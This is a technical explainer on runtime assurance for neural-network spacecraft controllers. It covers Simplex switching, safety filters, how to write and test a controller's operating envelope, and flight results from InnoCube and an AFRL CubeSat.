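# Runtime assurance for learned spacecraft controllers and the assumption that they stay inside their operating envelope

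## Learned spacecraft controllers, runtime assurance and the operating envelope

A spacecraft controller is software that turns measurements of the vehicle's motion into commands for its wheels, magnets and thrusters. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from the equations of motion. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is instead trained at length in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which scores every action it takes. Nobody can predict from a network's weights what it will do in every situation, so engineers often pair it with runtime assurance (RTA), an onboard system that checks the controller's commands during operation and overrides dangerous ones.

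Engineers test a learned controller over a stated range of states, vehicle parameters, disturbances, faults, sensor errors and timing, called its controller envelope. The case for flying the controller relies partly on the in-envelope assumption, which is that flight conditions will stay inside this range. Parts of the RTA depend on the same assumption because engineers tune them on data from inside the envelope. If the assumption is false, the controller and some of its protection may fail together. How much protection remains varies between RTA components.

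### How training produces a controller

Attitude is the direction a spacecraft points. An attitude controller turns the spacecraft so that an antenna faces the ground or a camera faces its target. It usually does this by speeding up or slowing down reaction wheels, which are small flywheels inside the spacecraft. Torque on a wheel in one direction turns the spacecraft in the other. A docking controller must also steer the spacecraft's position towards another vehicle that is moving along an orbit.

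InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technische Universität Berlin, carries two attitude controllers, one conventional and one learned. The conventional one is a proportional-derivative (PD) law. Once a second it commands, in simplified form,

torque = −k_p × (pointing error) − k_d × (rate of turn)

with two fixed gains, k_p and k_d. A larger error gives a harder push and a faster turn gives more braking, and an engineer can analyse the whole thing on paper.

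*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the learned controller was trained. The network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rates of turn, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, and outputs three wheel torques. Training started from arbitrary weights. A simulator modelled the satellite's flight, a formula called the reward scored each second of it, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the score. The reward was high for holding within about 1° of the target, moderate for closing in on it and negative for drifting away, with deductions for fast spinning and jerky commands. The last round of training ran for a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

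Networks tend to interpolate well but extrapolate badly, so the team varied the simulated satellite from run to run. Its moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) differed by up to 15% per axis, starting spins went up to 5°/s per axis, and the sensor noise was 20% stronger than in the team's vacuum-chamber measurements. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a network of this kind is typically deterministic, meaning that identical inputs give identical commands (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*). This makes the network's behavior repeatable but does not make it safe.

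### Why a good average is not a safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning pushes up an average. In symbols, it maximises

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step, γ is a discount factor a little below one (0.95 for InnoCube's wheels) and E is the average over the conditions that the simulator happens to draw. Suppose one docking controller scores 100 in 999 runs and 0 in the thousandth, where it hits the other vehicle. Its average is 99.9. A duller controller that scores 99.8 every single time comes out worse. Designers can add a heavy penalty for collisions, and they do, but a penalty is a price, and a large enough gain elsewhere can pay it.

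In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, a paper for the European Space Agency's guidance and control conference in Seville, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) tried to improve on penalties. Their simulated servicer docks with a client and then refuels it. Seventeen operational limits apply during docking, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and a maximum closing speed that depends on distance. When the policy violated a limit in training, the run could end early, with a probability set by the size of the violation. This enforcement tightened over the first half of training.

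The baseline was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. The LQR captured the client in every episode but broke limits on 33.1% of time steps, because a sum of squares cannot represent a constraint such as staying inside the cone. The learned policy captured the client in 78.7 ± 21.1% of episodes, and its aggregate violation rate was a third of the LQR's. If that rate also counts time steps, the learned policy broke limits on about 11% of them.

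Which of the two is preferable depends on how serious a missed capture would be compared with a breach. Neither is guaranteed to prevent either outcome. Arora and colleagues would deploy a single network of 75,273 parameters, with no supervisory monitor and no onboard optimisation. That is attractive for a small flight processor, but the seventeen limits only influence the network's training, and nothing enforces them in flight.

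### The Simplex arrangement

Most runtime assurance descends from an idea that had nothing to do with neural networks. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, the computer scientist Lui Sha published *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001, a paper about switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The architecture goes by the name Simplex. Put a learned controller in the high-performance seat and one control cycle runs like this:

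1. Sensors deliver readings, and an estimator turns them into a state: position, velocity, attitude, rate of turn.
2. The learned controller computes a command from that state.
3. A monitor checks where the command would take the vehicle. It either compares the state with a safe region that engineers worked out beforehand or simulates the fallback controller forward from that point.
4. The decision logic passes the command on if the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. If not, the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, gets the actuators.
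5. In a latched design the fallback keeps control until some release condition holds. In an unlatched one the learned controller returns as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe region.

Only some of these parts have to be right. In the original Simplex, as Mehmood (2021) lays it out, the fallback and the decision module belong to the trusted computing base, and the high-performance controller does not. (Mehmood's own variant removes the need to trust the fallback too. It has the fallback supply a whole sequence of commands in advance, and the decision module keeps a stored sequence in reserve.)

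The difficult part of step 4 is timing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, distinguishes states that currently break no rule from the safe set, the states from which the vehicle can keep following the rules. For example, a servicer might be approaching a client 50 m away with thrusters that can slow it by 0.01 m/s². To stop within distance d at deceleration a, its speed can be at most √(2ad), which is √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1 m/s. At 1.2 m/s it has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The decision logic has to act before the servicer reaches the 1 m/s boundary, which is the hard limit, the last point at which the fallback can still save the vehicle.

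A runtime assurance (RTA) system can supervise a human as well as a computer. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived. An automatic collision-avoidance system, which is an RTA system with the pilot as primary controller, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues open their tutorial with this case because it shows the main advantage of RTA, which is that the safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers can therefore replace a neural network without redoing the proof. The tutorial also cautions that RTA is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller, and that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real vehicle departs significantly from that model.

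*Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016) applies Simplex to a small satellite. The decision module switches to the backup if the unverified controller is misbehaving or if circumstances have forced it to operate outside predetermined conditions. Switching for the second reason, before anything has visibly gone wrong, requires a watchdog, a monitor that estimates whether the learned controller is still operating in conditions like those it was tested in.

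### Switching and filtering

In a pure Simplex design the actuators follow either the learned controller or the fallback. A safety filter in the narrower sense edits the command instead. Each cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖, subject to the safety conditions

where u_des is the command from the learned controller. A safe command goes through untouched, and an unsafe one changes by as little as possible. The safety conditions usually come from barrier functions, expressions that stay at or above zero inside the safe set.

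Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues favour filters where the architecture allows them, because a filter can enforce many constraints at once. A switch generally covers only one or a few, and tends to intervene earlier than necessary. But a filter has to act on the low-level commands. If the learned controller only issues waypoints and another supplier's software drives the wheels, the remaining options are a switch or a governor, which adjusts the target instead of the command.

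Some constraints are also hard to write as barrier functions. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS programme, in which engineers assured fourteen constraints involving a satellite's motion, power, temperature and neighbours. They used a filter for most of the constraints and a switch for the rest, including fuel use.

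In the same programme, networks trained with the RTA in the loop and no penalty for its interventions flew into risky states and depended on the RTA to take over. A clean safety record in such a case applies only to the network and RTA together, so it does not apply if an engineer later moves the network to a vehicle with a different filter.

### What has flown

The University of Würzburg has the clearest claim to having flown a learned control law in orbit. On 30 October 2025, its neural network directly commanded the wheels of the InnoCube satellite and brought it to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. That December, a retrained version came within 1° in all 13 manoeuvres, flown in series of seven and six. The university's announcement, *World Premiere in Space* (11 November 2025), called the October test a world first. In the technical paper, Djebko and colleagues say more precisely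 that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first AI-based attitude controller to have oriented a spacecraft in orbit. An earlier attempt on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT did not get beyond simulation and ground testing.

The PD law succeeded in three of seven cases and two of six. This was not a fair comparison, because InnoCube's mission only needed pointing to within 17° and nobody had tuned the PD law to do better. The pointing figures also come from adding up gyroscope readings, with no star tracker to check them, so they describe control relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude.

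InnoCube's runtime assurance, the Safety Cage, is close to the simplest possible Simplex design. A module running in parallel compares telemetry with fixed limits, such as 20°/s for the body and 1,500 rpm for two of the wheels (700 for the third). A breach shuts the controller off and leaves the satellite idle, with no actuator commands. Idling is an acceptable fallback here because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and gains power even while tumbling. No experiment triggered the cage, so the flights provide evidence about the network, over sessions of at most 15 minutes, but hardly any about the handover.

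The other prominent claim comes from Shield AI (2026), a defence company, which announced in August that its Hivemind "AI pilot" had run on a NOVI Space satellite. Over 24 hours, the spacecraft executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and that SAFE, onboard software from Sedaro, had approved. The satellite led a constellation of six, five of which were virtual. Hivemind acted as a planner, balancing imaging tasks, battery charge, spacecraft health and pointing. The company does not state that Hivemind is a neural network or was trained by reinforcement learning, nor does it report how many commands SAFE refused. Checking generated commands before execution follows the RTA pattern, but the announcement is weak evidence about learned control laws.

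Two further CubeSat experiments appeared in October 2026. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues flew a learned network that set attitude waypoints, while the satellite's own control system drove the wheels. Rowen and Chung (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, used a learned vision model to find the Moon in thermal images and used its detections for closed-loop attitude control. In that experiment the learned component is perception, which can fail in different ways from a learned controller.

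### The controller envelope, the filter assumptions and the calibration distribution

Suppose a satellite with InnoCube's body and wheels carries a camera and must turn to a new target without sweeping the camera across the Sun. Three separate statements about conditions are relevant to this turn.

The controller envelope is the range of conditions over which the team has shown that the network performs. For example, the tests might cover the same conditions as the training, with initial spin rates up to 5°/s per axis and inertia within 15% of nominal.

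The filter assumptions are the conditions that the safety filter's proof requires. For the Sun rule, the proof shows that the spacecraft can stop turning in time. A body turning at rate ω, with available deceleration α, needs an angle of ω²/(2α) to come to rest. At the wheels' full torque, a stop from 10°/s takes about 19°, so the filter must begin braking while the Sun is at least that far away. The proof therefore assumes full torque, accurate gyroscopes and a control loop that runs on time, but it assumes nothing about the network.

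The calibration distribution matters when the team sets a threshold from data. For example, the team may want the fallback to take over if a turn takes too long. The team simulates a batch of turns, keeps them out of training, and picks a time limit that nearly all of them meet. A method such as conformal calibration then gives a stated probability that the next turn will also meet the limit, provided that turn comes from the same distribution as the held-back batch.

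InnoCube's records show that one manoeuvre on 13 December 2025 began with a spin of 6.16°/s about one axis, outside the range of starting spins used in training but far inside the cage's 20°/s limit. The network still settled the satellite in 58 seconds. This was a modest excursion, since simulated turns may well have passed through such rates midway. A controller can leave the envelope without failing, but the team then loses its evidence that the controller will cope.

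A safety filter's assumptions can stop holding even while the controller stays inside its envelope. Shortly before the first test, new safety rules cut the permitted wheel acceleration from 336 rpm/s to 50 rpm/s, later raised to 100 rpm/s, and the Würzburg team retrained the network to suit. If the spacecraft had also carried a Sun filter whose proof assumed the old torque, retraining the network would not have corrected the filter. At 100 rpm/s, stopping from 10°/s takes about 63° of rotation, but the filter would not intervene until only 19° remained.

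The calibration data can be wrong even when everything else is correct. After flying the seven turns, Djebko and colleagues simulated them. The simulated turns settled in 14 to 38 seconds, but the real ones took 44 to 96. The real wheels sometimes ignored commands near zero speed and could stay unresponsive for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. The simulator included neither fault. A 38-second time limit, matching the slowest simulated turn, would have taken control away from the network on all seven real turns, even though it was on its way to a good result each time.

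Teams often derive all three statements from a single simulator. If its wheel model is idealised, the real vehicle can leave the envelope, violate the proof's assumptions and fall outside the range of the calibration data at the same moment. Agreement among the three on the ground is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Two meanings of "certified"

In mathematics, a certificate is an object that proves a property of a model and that others can check. For example, a barrier certificate shows that trajectories starting in one region never enter another. The proof covers only the property as written. Gross and colleagues proved that the outputs of their backup controller, their decision module and the complete RTA system never violate a set of properties describing actuator limits, but a satellite could satisfy all of these properties and still point the wrong way.

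In regulation, certification is an authority's judgement that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class. The tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues gives commercial aviation as a demanding example, in which applicants must show that strict safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. It presents RTA as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers in this regulatory sense. An authority can consider a proof about the filter as part of its assessment, along with the test record, the operating limits and the evidence that the model matches the vehicle.

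A learned controller can also be approved for flight without a mathematical certificate. InnoCube's network had none, and Djebko and colleagues list formal verification as future work. The network's approval rested on a failure analysis, hard limits on the wheels, a 15-minute time limit and the satellite's ability to tumble without harm.

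## Writing down the envelope and testing the controller against it

A written envelope has to begin by defining success, because a claim such as "the controller works up to 5°/s" has no clear meaning until "works" is defined. For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues counted a turn as complete once the pointing error had stayed below 1° on every axis for at least 15 seconds. With a definition like that, a team can write the envelope as follows.

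1. List every condition that could change the result: starting spin and wheel speeds, moments of inertia, disturbance torques, actuator health, sensor errors, delays, and the geometry of the task, such as where the Sun is. The simulator's settings are a good start, but they miss whatever the simulator leaves out.
2. Give each condition a range, with its units and axis, and state how the value changes during a manoeuvre.
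3. Add joint restrictions, which rule out combinations even though each value is acceptable on its own.
4. Record three ranges for each condition: the range used in training, the range the tests covered and the range the team claims.
5. Note whether the spacecraft can measure the condition in flight, can only estimate it, or can do neither.
6. Test the controller inside the claimed range, at its edges and some way past them, then cut the claim back to what the results support.

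### Ranges, restrictions and what the satellite can measure

How a value changes over time matters most for sensor errors. InnoCube's simulator gave each gyroscope a constant offset, drawn once per run, and random noise, drawn afresh at every step. The real satellite estimates its attitude by summing gyroscope readings, so the attitude error from an offset grows in proportion to time, while the error from noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of time. On the z axis, the typical offset in training was 0.098°/s and the typical noise 0.011°/s. Over a one-minute turn, at one reading a second, the offset produces an attitude error of about 5.9° and the noise about 0.08°. An envelope entry of "gyroscope error up to 0.1°/s" would not distinguish between the two.

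In orbit, the y-axis gyroscope had an offset of 0.761°/s, more than fifty times the typical value in training for that axis. The team estimated the offset from telemetry and corrected for it, so the network only had to handle the remaining error. The envelope entry should therefore read "offset after calibration", and it is only as accurate as the latest calibration. The entry should also include temperature, because the noise figures came from vacuum-chamber data between about −4°C and 16°C, the range the team expected in orbit.

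Actuator health needs a formula before it can have a range. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), which concerns a floating test robot with eight thrusters and one reaction wheel, uses

thrust delivered = s × (thrust commanded) + δ

with s and δ both between 0 and 1. A partly blocked thruster has s below 1, a dead one has s = 0, and a valve jammed open has s = 1 and a positive δ. Training starts with no faults and works up to a maximum of four.

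Separate ranges for the eight values of s and the eight of δ form a 16-dimensional box, but the training covers much less than the whole box. The box includes a thruster that is both partly blocked and leaking, which none of the three fault types produces, and five faulty thrusters at once, which the training doesn't include. The entry needs joint restrictions that allow only one kind of fault per thruster and no more than four faulty thrusters.

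Other joint restrictions come from physics. To stop a spin, a reaction wheel has to take up the body's angular momentum:

change in wheel speed = (body inertia ÷ wheel inertia) × spin rate

With InnoCube's figures for the x axis, the ratio is 0.0428 ÷ 0.0000568, or about 754, so the wheel must change speed by about 126 rpm to absorb each 1°/s of spin. The wheel's limit was 1,500 rpm. Stopping a 5°/s spin takes 628 rpm, which is within the limit if the wheel starts at rest. If the wheel is already turning at 1,000 rpm in the direction that adds to this, it would have to reach 1,628 rpm. No network can stop that spin with the wheels alone, even though each starting value looks acceptable when listed separately.

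The satellite can measure spin rates and delays directly in flight. Some other readings are less reliable than they look. InnoCube's reported wheel speed once jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's attitude did not react, so the jump was an error in the reading. Inertia and residual magnetism must be estimated, and the Würzburg team inferred both on the ground from telemetry.

A controller can also estimate lost wheel torque while it steers the satellite. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) demonstrates this in simulation with different numbers of wheels and levels of degradation. The estimate generally works only while the satellite is turning, because a weak wheel looks like a healthy one when it isn't being used. A satellite also can't detect a constant gyroscope offset from its gyroscopes alone. It needs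 a second sensor, such as a star tracker.

### Trained, tested and claimed ranges

Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings from chosen ranges for every training run, in the hope that the real vehicle will behave like one more variation. InnoCube's history shows why copying those ranges into the envelope would be a mistake, even though the team already has them on file.

The network that flew in October 2025 had not yet been retrained for the new safety limits. Its simulated turns had all begun from standstill, with the wheels' full acceleration available. The real turn began with the spacecraft spinning at 2.3°/s and 1.7°/s about two axes, under the new, much lower acceleration limit. The network still handled the turn, so it could work outside its training range, but nobody could have known that without trying it.

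For the December version, the team widened the range of starting spins to 5°/s per axis but narrowed the range of starting wheel speeds from ±500 rpm to zero. Retraining changes the weights that produced the earlier behavior, so the October network's good results at 500 rpm are weak evidence about how the December network will behave there. An envelope carried over from October would therefore give the wrong range of wheel speeds.

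A team that wants to claim a condition as part of the envelope needs to test the controller on it in separate runs, with the weights fixed and a pass mark chosen beforehand. Training only raises the average score, so a network can be trained on a condition a million times and still handle it badly.

The claimed range should also leave some margin, as InnoCube's magnetism illustrates. The satellite was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field exerted a torque on it. Onboard coils were supposed to cancel the effect, and the simulation allowed for an error of up to 25%. The team then decided, for safety reasons, to use one set of coils instead of two, and judged that the 25% range still covered this case. On the x axis, the satellite's magnetic moment was 0.459 A·m² and one coil can nominally cancel 0.35, which leaves 24%. But the team's checks of the coils gave values from 0.31 to 0.39,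 and a coil at 0.31 would leave 32%, outside the range. The wheels were far stronger than this disturbance, so exceeding the range would have had little effect, but a reviewer would want the calculation written down.

The envelope should also record the range of delays used in training separately from the range covered in tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes networks that trained with random delays and then steered a simulated satellite through the real flight computer of ArgoMoon, a small Italian spacecraft. The networks reached their target regions over tens of experiments, which the paper attributes to the random delays in training. The training range was whatever the team put into the simulator, but the experiments covered only the delays that this computer happened to produce.

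### Combinations that nobody tested

Suppose a team has tested every value on its list. It may still have missed many combinations, and Kuhn (2024), in *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a small example with four yes-or-no variables and four tests. With spacecraft conditions in place of Kuhn's letters, the tests are:

| Test | Fast spin | Heavy body | Weak wheel | Long delay |
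|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The tests include both values of every condition, so checking each condition separately reveals no gaps. The six pairs of conditions have four combinations each, for a total of 24, and the tests cover 19. The five missing combinations include a fast spin with a heavy body and a fast spin with a weak wheel, which are probably the two that would worry an engineer most.

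Random simulation does not reliably fill such gaps. If a simulator draws each condition independently and evenly from its range, any given condition will fall in the outermost tenth of its range in one run in ten. Three given conditions will all do so in one run in a thousand, and seven in one run in ten million. A campaign of 5,000 runs would contain about five cases where all three conditions are that extreme, and almost certainly none where all seven are.

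Combinatorial testing chooses runs that together cover every pair of condition values. With seven conditions, each at a low, middle and high value, the full grid has 2,187 combinations but only 189 pairs of values. A standard 18-run design covers all the pairs, and 18 runs are few enough to do on flight hardware. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, propose the approach for describing a model's operating envelope, judging how the model might perform outside it, and detecting when the model is leaving it.

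The argument for stopping at pairs or triples is that past software failures have usually involved only a few factors. Kuhn reports that in 15 years of recall data on medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Across other kinds of software, no known failure involved more than six. Whether neural controllers follow the same pattern is an open question. A network mixes all its inputs in every calculation, and it may fail somewhere between the low, middle and high values that the tests used.

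Standards for life-critical aviation software require tests that exercise the decisions in the code. This approach does not work for a neural network, which runs the same code whatever its input. A handful of tests could satisfy the requirement and reveal almost nothing about rare inputs.

A common criticism of combinatorial testing is that its coverage figures include many combinations that never occur in nature. Joint restrictions partly address this by removing impossible combinations before coverage is calculated. A team can also search for failures directly with adaptive stress testing, in which an algorithm steers simulated disturbances towards a failure and learns from each attempt which disturbances bring the system closer to one. This can find failures between the grid points, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

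### An envelope for the AFRL pointing task

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew a simple pointing task on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite the size of six 10 cm cubes. The satellite had to point a sensor in a set direction as it orbited the Earth. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues report that the sensor had to stay within 30° of the target direction and at least 45° from the Sun. The target direction was fixed relative to the orbit, so the Sun's direction relative to the target changed as the satellite moved.

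These limits already contain a joint restriction. Let σ be the angle between the Sun and the target. If σ is less than 45°, the sensor has to turn away from the target by at least 45° − σ. The pointing limit allows 30°, so both limits can hold only if

45° − σ ≤ 30°, that is, σ ≥ 15°

In a low orbit of about 95 minutes, the Sun can move through this frame at 3.8° per minute. If it passes straight over the target, it stays within 15° of the target for about eight minutes, during which no controller can satisfy both limits. The envelope should specify both limits when σ is 15° or more, and only the Sun limit when σ is smaller.

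The published account has no ranges for the other conditions. The table below gives illustrative ranges for a satellite with InnoCube's body and wheels and AFRL's task. Its claimed and tested figures are invented, except for the 15° that follows from the two limits. Most of the training figures are also invented.

| Condition | Trained | Tested | Claimed | Known in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
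| Starting spin, per axis | ±5°/s | ±6°/s | ±4°/s | Measured |
| Starting speed of x and y wheels | ±1,000 rpm | ±1,200 rpm | ±1,100 rpm | Measured, poorly near zero |
| Moments of inertia, per axis | ±15% | ±20% | ±10% | Estimated from turns |
| Disturbance torque | 0–5 µN·m | 0–6 µN·m | 0–4 µN·m | Estimated from wheel speeds |
| Share of commanded wheel torque delivered | 60–100%, all wheels | 70–100%, one wheel at a time | 80–100%, one wheel at a time | Estimated while turning |
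| Gyroscope offset after calibration | ±0.10°/s | ±0.10°/s | ±0.05°/s | Only with a second sensor |
| Delay from measurement to command | 0–2 s | 0–3 s | 0–1 s | Measured |
| Time between attitude commands | 60–180 s | 30–180 s | 90–180 s | Measured |
| Angle between Sun and target | 0–180° | 0–180° | 15–180° for both limits | Computed from the orbit |

The claimed range of wheel speeds is wider than the training range, which is acceptable here because the tests covered an even wider range. For wheel torque, the training included several weak wheels at once but the tests included only one, so the claim is limited to one weak wheel.

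The first three lines need a joint restriction. With the heaviest body that the team claims, each 1°/s of spin costs the x wheel about 138 rpm, so the starting values must satisfy

|wheel speed| + 138 × |spin| ≤ 1,500 rpm

At 4°/s this limits the wheel to about 950 rpm, not the 1,100 in the table. A real restriction would be tighter, since the wheels also need some spare speed to make the turn.

### From simulation to orbit

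The AFRL team trained its waypoint-setting network on a simple model built from textbook equations and used the same model for thousands of test runs, including combinatorial and adaptive stress testing. It then moved to Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator, with a more detailed model of the satellite. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues recommend the simple model for rapid design changes because each run takes little computation. They do not list the faults found in simulation.

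The team then ran ten processor-in-the-loop tests, in which the network ran on the spacecraft's processor while a separate computer simulated the satellite's motion and sent back what its sensors would have read. Unlike a replay of recorded data, this closed loop shows how each command affects what the network sees next. New waypoints were arriving too quickly for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, so the team lowered the command rate. The tests also exposed an error in the waypoint calculation. Both faults were in the connection between network and vehicle, and thousands of runs on the simple model had evidently not revealed them. The first fault is why the table above includes a line on the time between commands.

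For the eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, the team added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, so that real electronics processed the commands. The paper credits the ground campaign as a whole with finding design and integration problems but names none that this stage found. The team did not inject actuator or sensor faults or measure the force that the actuators produced. If AFRL's envelope had an entry for actuator health, these tests would offer no hardware evidence for it. The ten earlier runs and these eight are far too few to establish a low failure rate, and their value lies in finding design and integration mistakes.

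AFRL (2026) announced in July that, in the flight test, the network had steered the satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention. A watchdog and safety guardrails ran in shadow mode, which meant they recorded what they would have done but could not act. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away and kept the 45° separation, but from about 1,250 seconds into the test it no longer met the 30° pointing limit.

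Whether this was a shortcoming depends on the angle between the Sun and the target. If the Sun came within 15° of the target, the lapse was unavoidable and the network broke the right limit. If the angle was larger, the network stayed farther from the Sun than necessary. An envelope that specified this angle would have shown in advance which case applied.

The flight matched the ground tests well. Simulated and actual attitudes typically differed by less than 5°, with the largest differences while the satellite was settling after big turns. Rates of turn also largely agreed. But the team made these comparison runs after the flight, using the actual initial conditions. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues explain that nobody can know the starting state precisely days or weeks ahead. The agreement shows that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion once the starting point is known, but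 not that the team could have predicted this flight or that the starting point would fall inside the tested range.

The same tools allow a more demanding comparison. Before the flight, the team would simulate trajectories from many starting conditions in the claimed envelope and store the resulting band. After the flight, it would check whether the real trajectory stayed inside that band. The 5° figure is also useful for the next envelope. If simulation and flight can differ by that much, a simulated run that stays at least 46° from the Sun should not count as a clear pass, and a team might ask for 50°.

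InnoCube's simulator was much worse than AFRL's at predicting how long turns would take. A likely reason is that InnoCube's network commanded the wheels directly and had to deal with all their quirks, whereas AFRL's network issued occasional waypoints and left the wheels to a conventional controller. The AFRL result is therefore weak evidence of how well a simple simulation would work for a network that drives actuators itself. It also comes from conditions that the simulations represented well, so it is not evidence of what happens outside those conditions.

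### Performance past the edge of training

The best figures for this come from a simulation study, *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, preprint, June 2026). It presents AMPLE-GNC, a guidance, navigation and control system with a learned controller that adapts to actuator faults. The controller uses a technique called Rapid Motor Adaptation. In its usual form, one network first learns to control the vehicle in simulation, with the current fault given as an input. A second network then learns to infer the fault from recent commands and the resulting motion, because that input isn't available in flight.

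Shojaei tested two kinds of fault in Basilisk. In a sign fault, an actuator pushes in the opposite direction to its command. In a gain fault, it pushes too strongly or too weakly.

| Controller | Condition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive learned controller | Sign faults, inside training range | 97.8% |
| Adaptive learned controller | Gain faults, inside training range | 94.4% |
| Best classical adaptive controller | Gain faults | 55% |
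| PD law with no knowledge of faults | Faults | 0% |
| Learned controller without fault inference, trained from scratch | Faults | 0% |
| Adaptive learned controller, retrained | Beyond the training range | 57–67% |

The PD law fails on sign faults because its push against the pointing error is reversed, which drives the satellite further away, and the push gets stronger as the error grows. With a gain fault, a PD law normally tolerates a moderate loss of strength and just responds more slowly. If the 0% recovery rate here covers gain faults too, either the faults were severe or the definition of recovery was strict.

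Outside the training range, the failure rate rises from between 2% and 6% to between 33% and 43%, more than a fivefold increase. This was after a retrain that Shojaei calls "split-conformant", apparently meaning that it kept training and test cases separate. The abstract doesn't give the fault ranges or the number of runs, so readers can't tell how far outside the training range the faults lay or how much of the spread between 33% and 43% is due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall increase unless the samples were tiny. All the results come from one simulator and one author, and nobody has flown the controller.

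Shojaei also found that four times as much training data from the same range made performance outside that range worse. Shojaei concludes that generalisation depends on how broad the randomisation is, not on how much data there is.

A simple example shows how extra training data could do harm. Suppose the training gains lie between 0.7 and 1.3, and a network has to estimate the gain from noisy readings. The best estimate is an average of the gains that could have produced those readings, weighted by likelihood. It never falls below 0.7, because training contains no lower gain, and more data from the same range brings the network closer to this estimate. If an actuator then drops to a gain of 0.4, the network estimates 0.7, the controller compensates by commanding 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43 times the usual torque, and the satellite gets 0.4 × 1.43 = 57% of the torque it needs. A less thoroughly trained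 network might by chance have estimated a lower gain. If training had included gains down to 0.3, the network could have learned to estimate 0.4. This is one possible mechanism, and AMPLE-GNC may have had a different problem.

The abstract gives more direct evidence that more data did not help than that breadth did, because it reports no side-by-side figures for a narrower and a wider range. Work on quite different data also suggests that breadth helps, though. Kuhn describes models trained to recognise aircraft in satellite images of Southern California (21,151 images) and Northern California (10,849). The model trained on the larger southern set did worse when applied to the north, while the model trained on the smaller northern set lost no performance when applied to the south. The difference lay in the combinations of image features, since 12% of the pairs found in the north never occurred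 in the south, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the north.

That is a single example, and Kuhn says the link between missing combinations and accuracy needs much more study. In a pilot study on one public dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied how unevenly the training data covered combinations of features. Uneven coverage sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not necessarily remove its effects.

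Running more simulations does not alone justify claiming a wider envelope for a spacecraft controller. The team has to widen the ranges the simulations cover or fill in missing combinations of conditions. Because a single network handles every condition with one set of weights, training that improves its handling of a badly damaged vehicle can worsen its handling of a healthy one. After widening the ranges, the team should therefore repeat the tests at the centre of the envelope as well as at the edge. It also needs new test cases from beyond the edge, because any old ones used in retraining are now part of the training range.

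## Building the safety filter and stating what its proof assumes

A written envelope describes where the learned controller works, but a safety filter also has to protect the spacecraft where the controller does not work. The filter's proof therefore relies on the physics of the vehicle and cannot rely on the controller's test results.

Suppose a satellite is turning about a single axis, bringing its camera towards the Sun, and the camera must not point inside a zone around the Sun. Let θ be the angle left before the camera reaches the edge of the zone, and w the rate at which that angle is shrinking. The wheels can change w in either direction at up to a, and disturbances such as magnetic torque can do so at up to d. The examples below use w = 2°/s, a = 0.04 rad/s² and d = 0.002 rad/s².

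### The safe set

The rule is θ ≥ 0. In the worst case the disturbance pushes towards the Sun throughout, which leaves a − d for braking. Stopping takes w/(a − d) seconds at an average rate of w/2, so the satellite turns through

stopping angle = w² / (2(a − d))

before it comes to rest. For 2°/s, or 0.0349 rad/s, this is 0.0160 rad, about 0.92°.

The safe set contains every combination of angle and rate that leaves at least this much room. While the satellite is turning towards the Sun, one function describes the set:

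h = 2(a − d)θ − w²

It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside.

A set is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside the set stays inside while that controller is running. Full braking makes this set forward invariant. A set is control invariant if at least one controller within the actuator limits makes it forward invariant. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues call the largest control-invariant set that obeys the rules the viability kernel. Outside it, no controller is guaranteed to prevent a violation.

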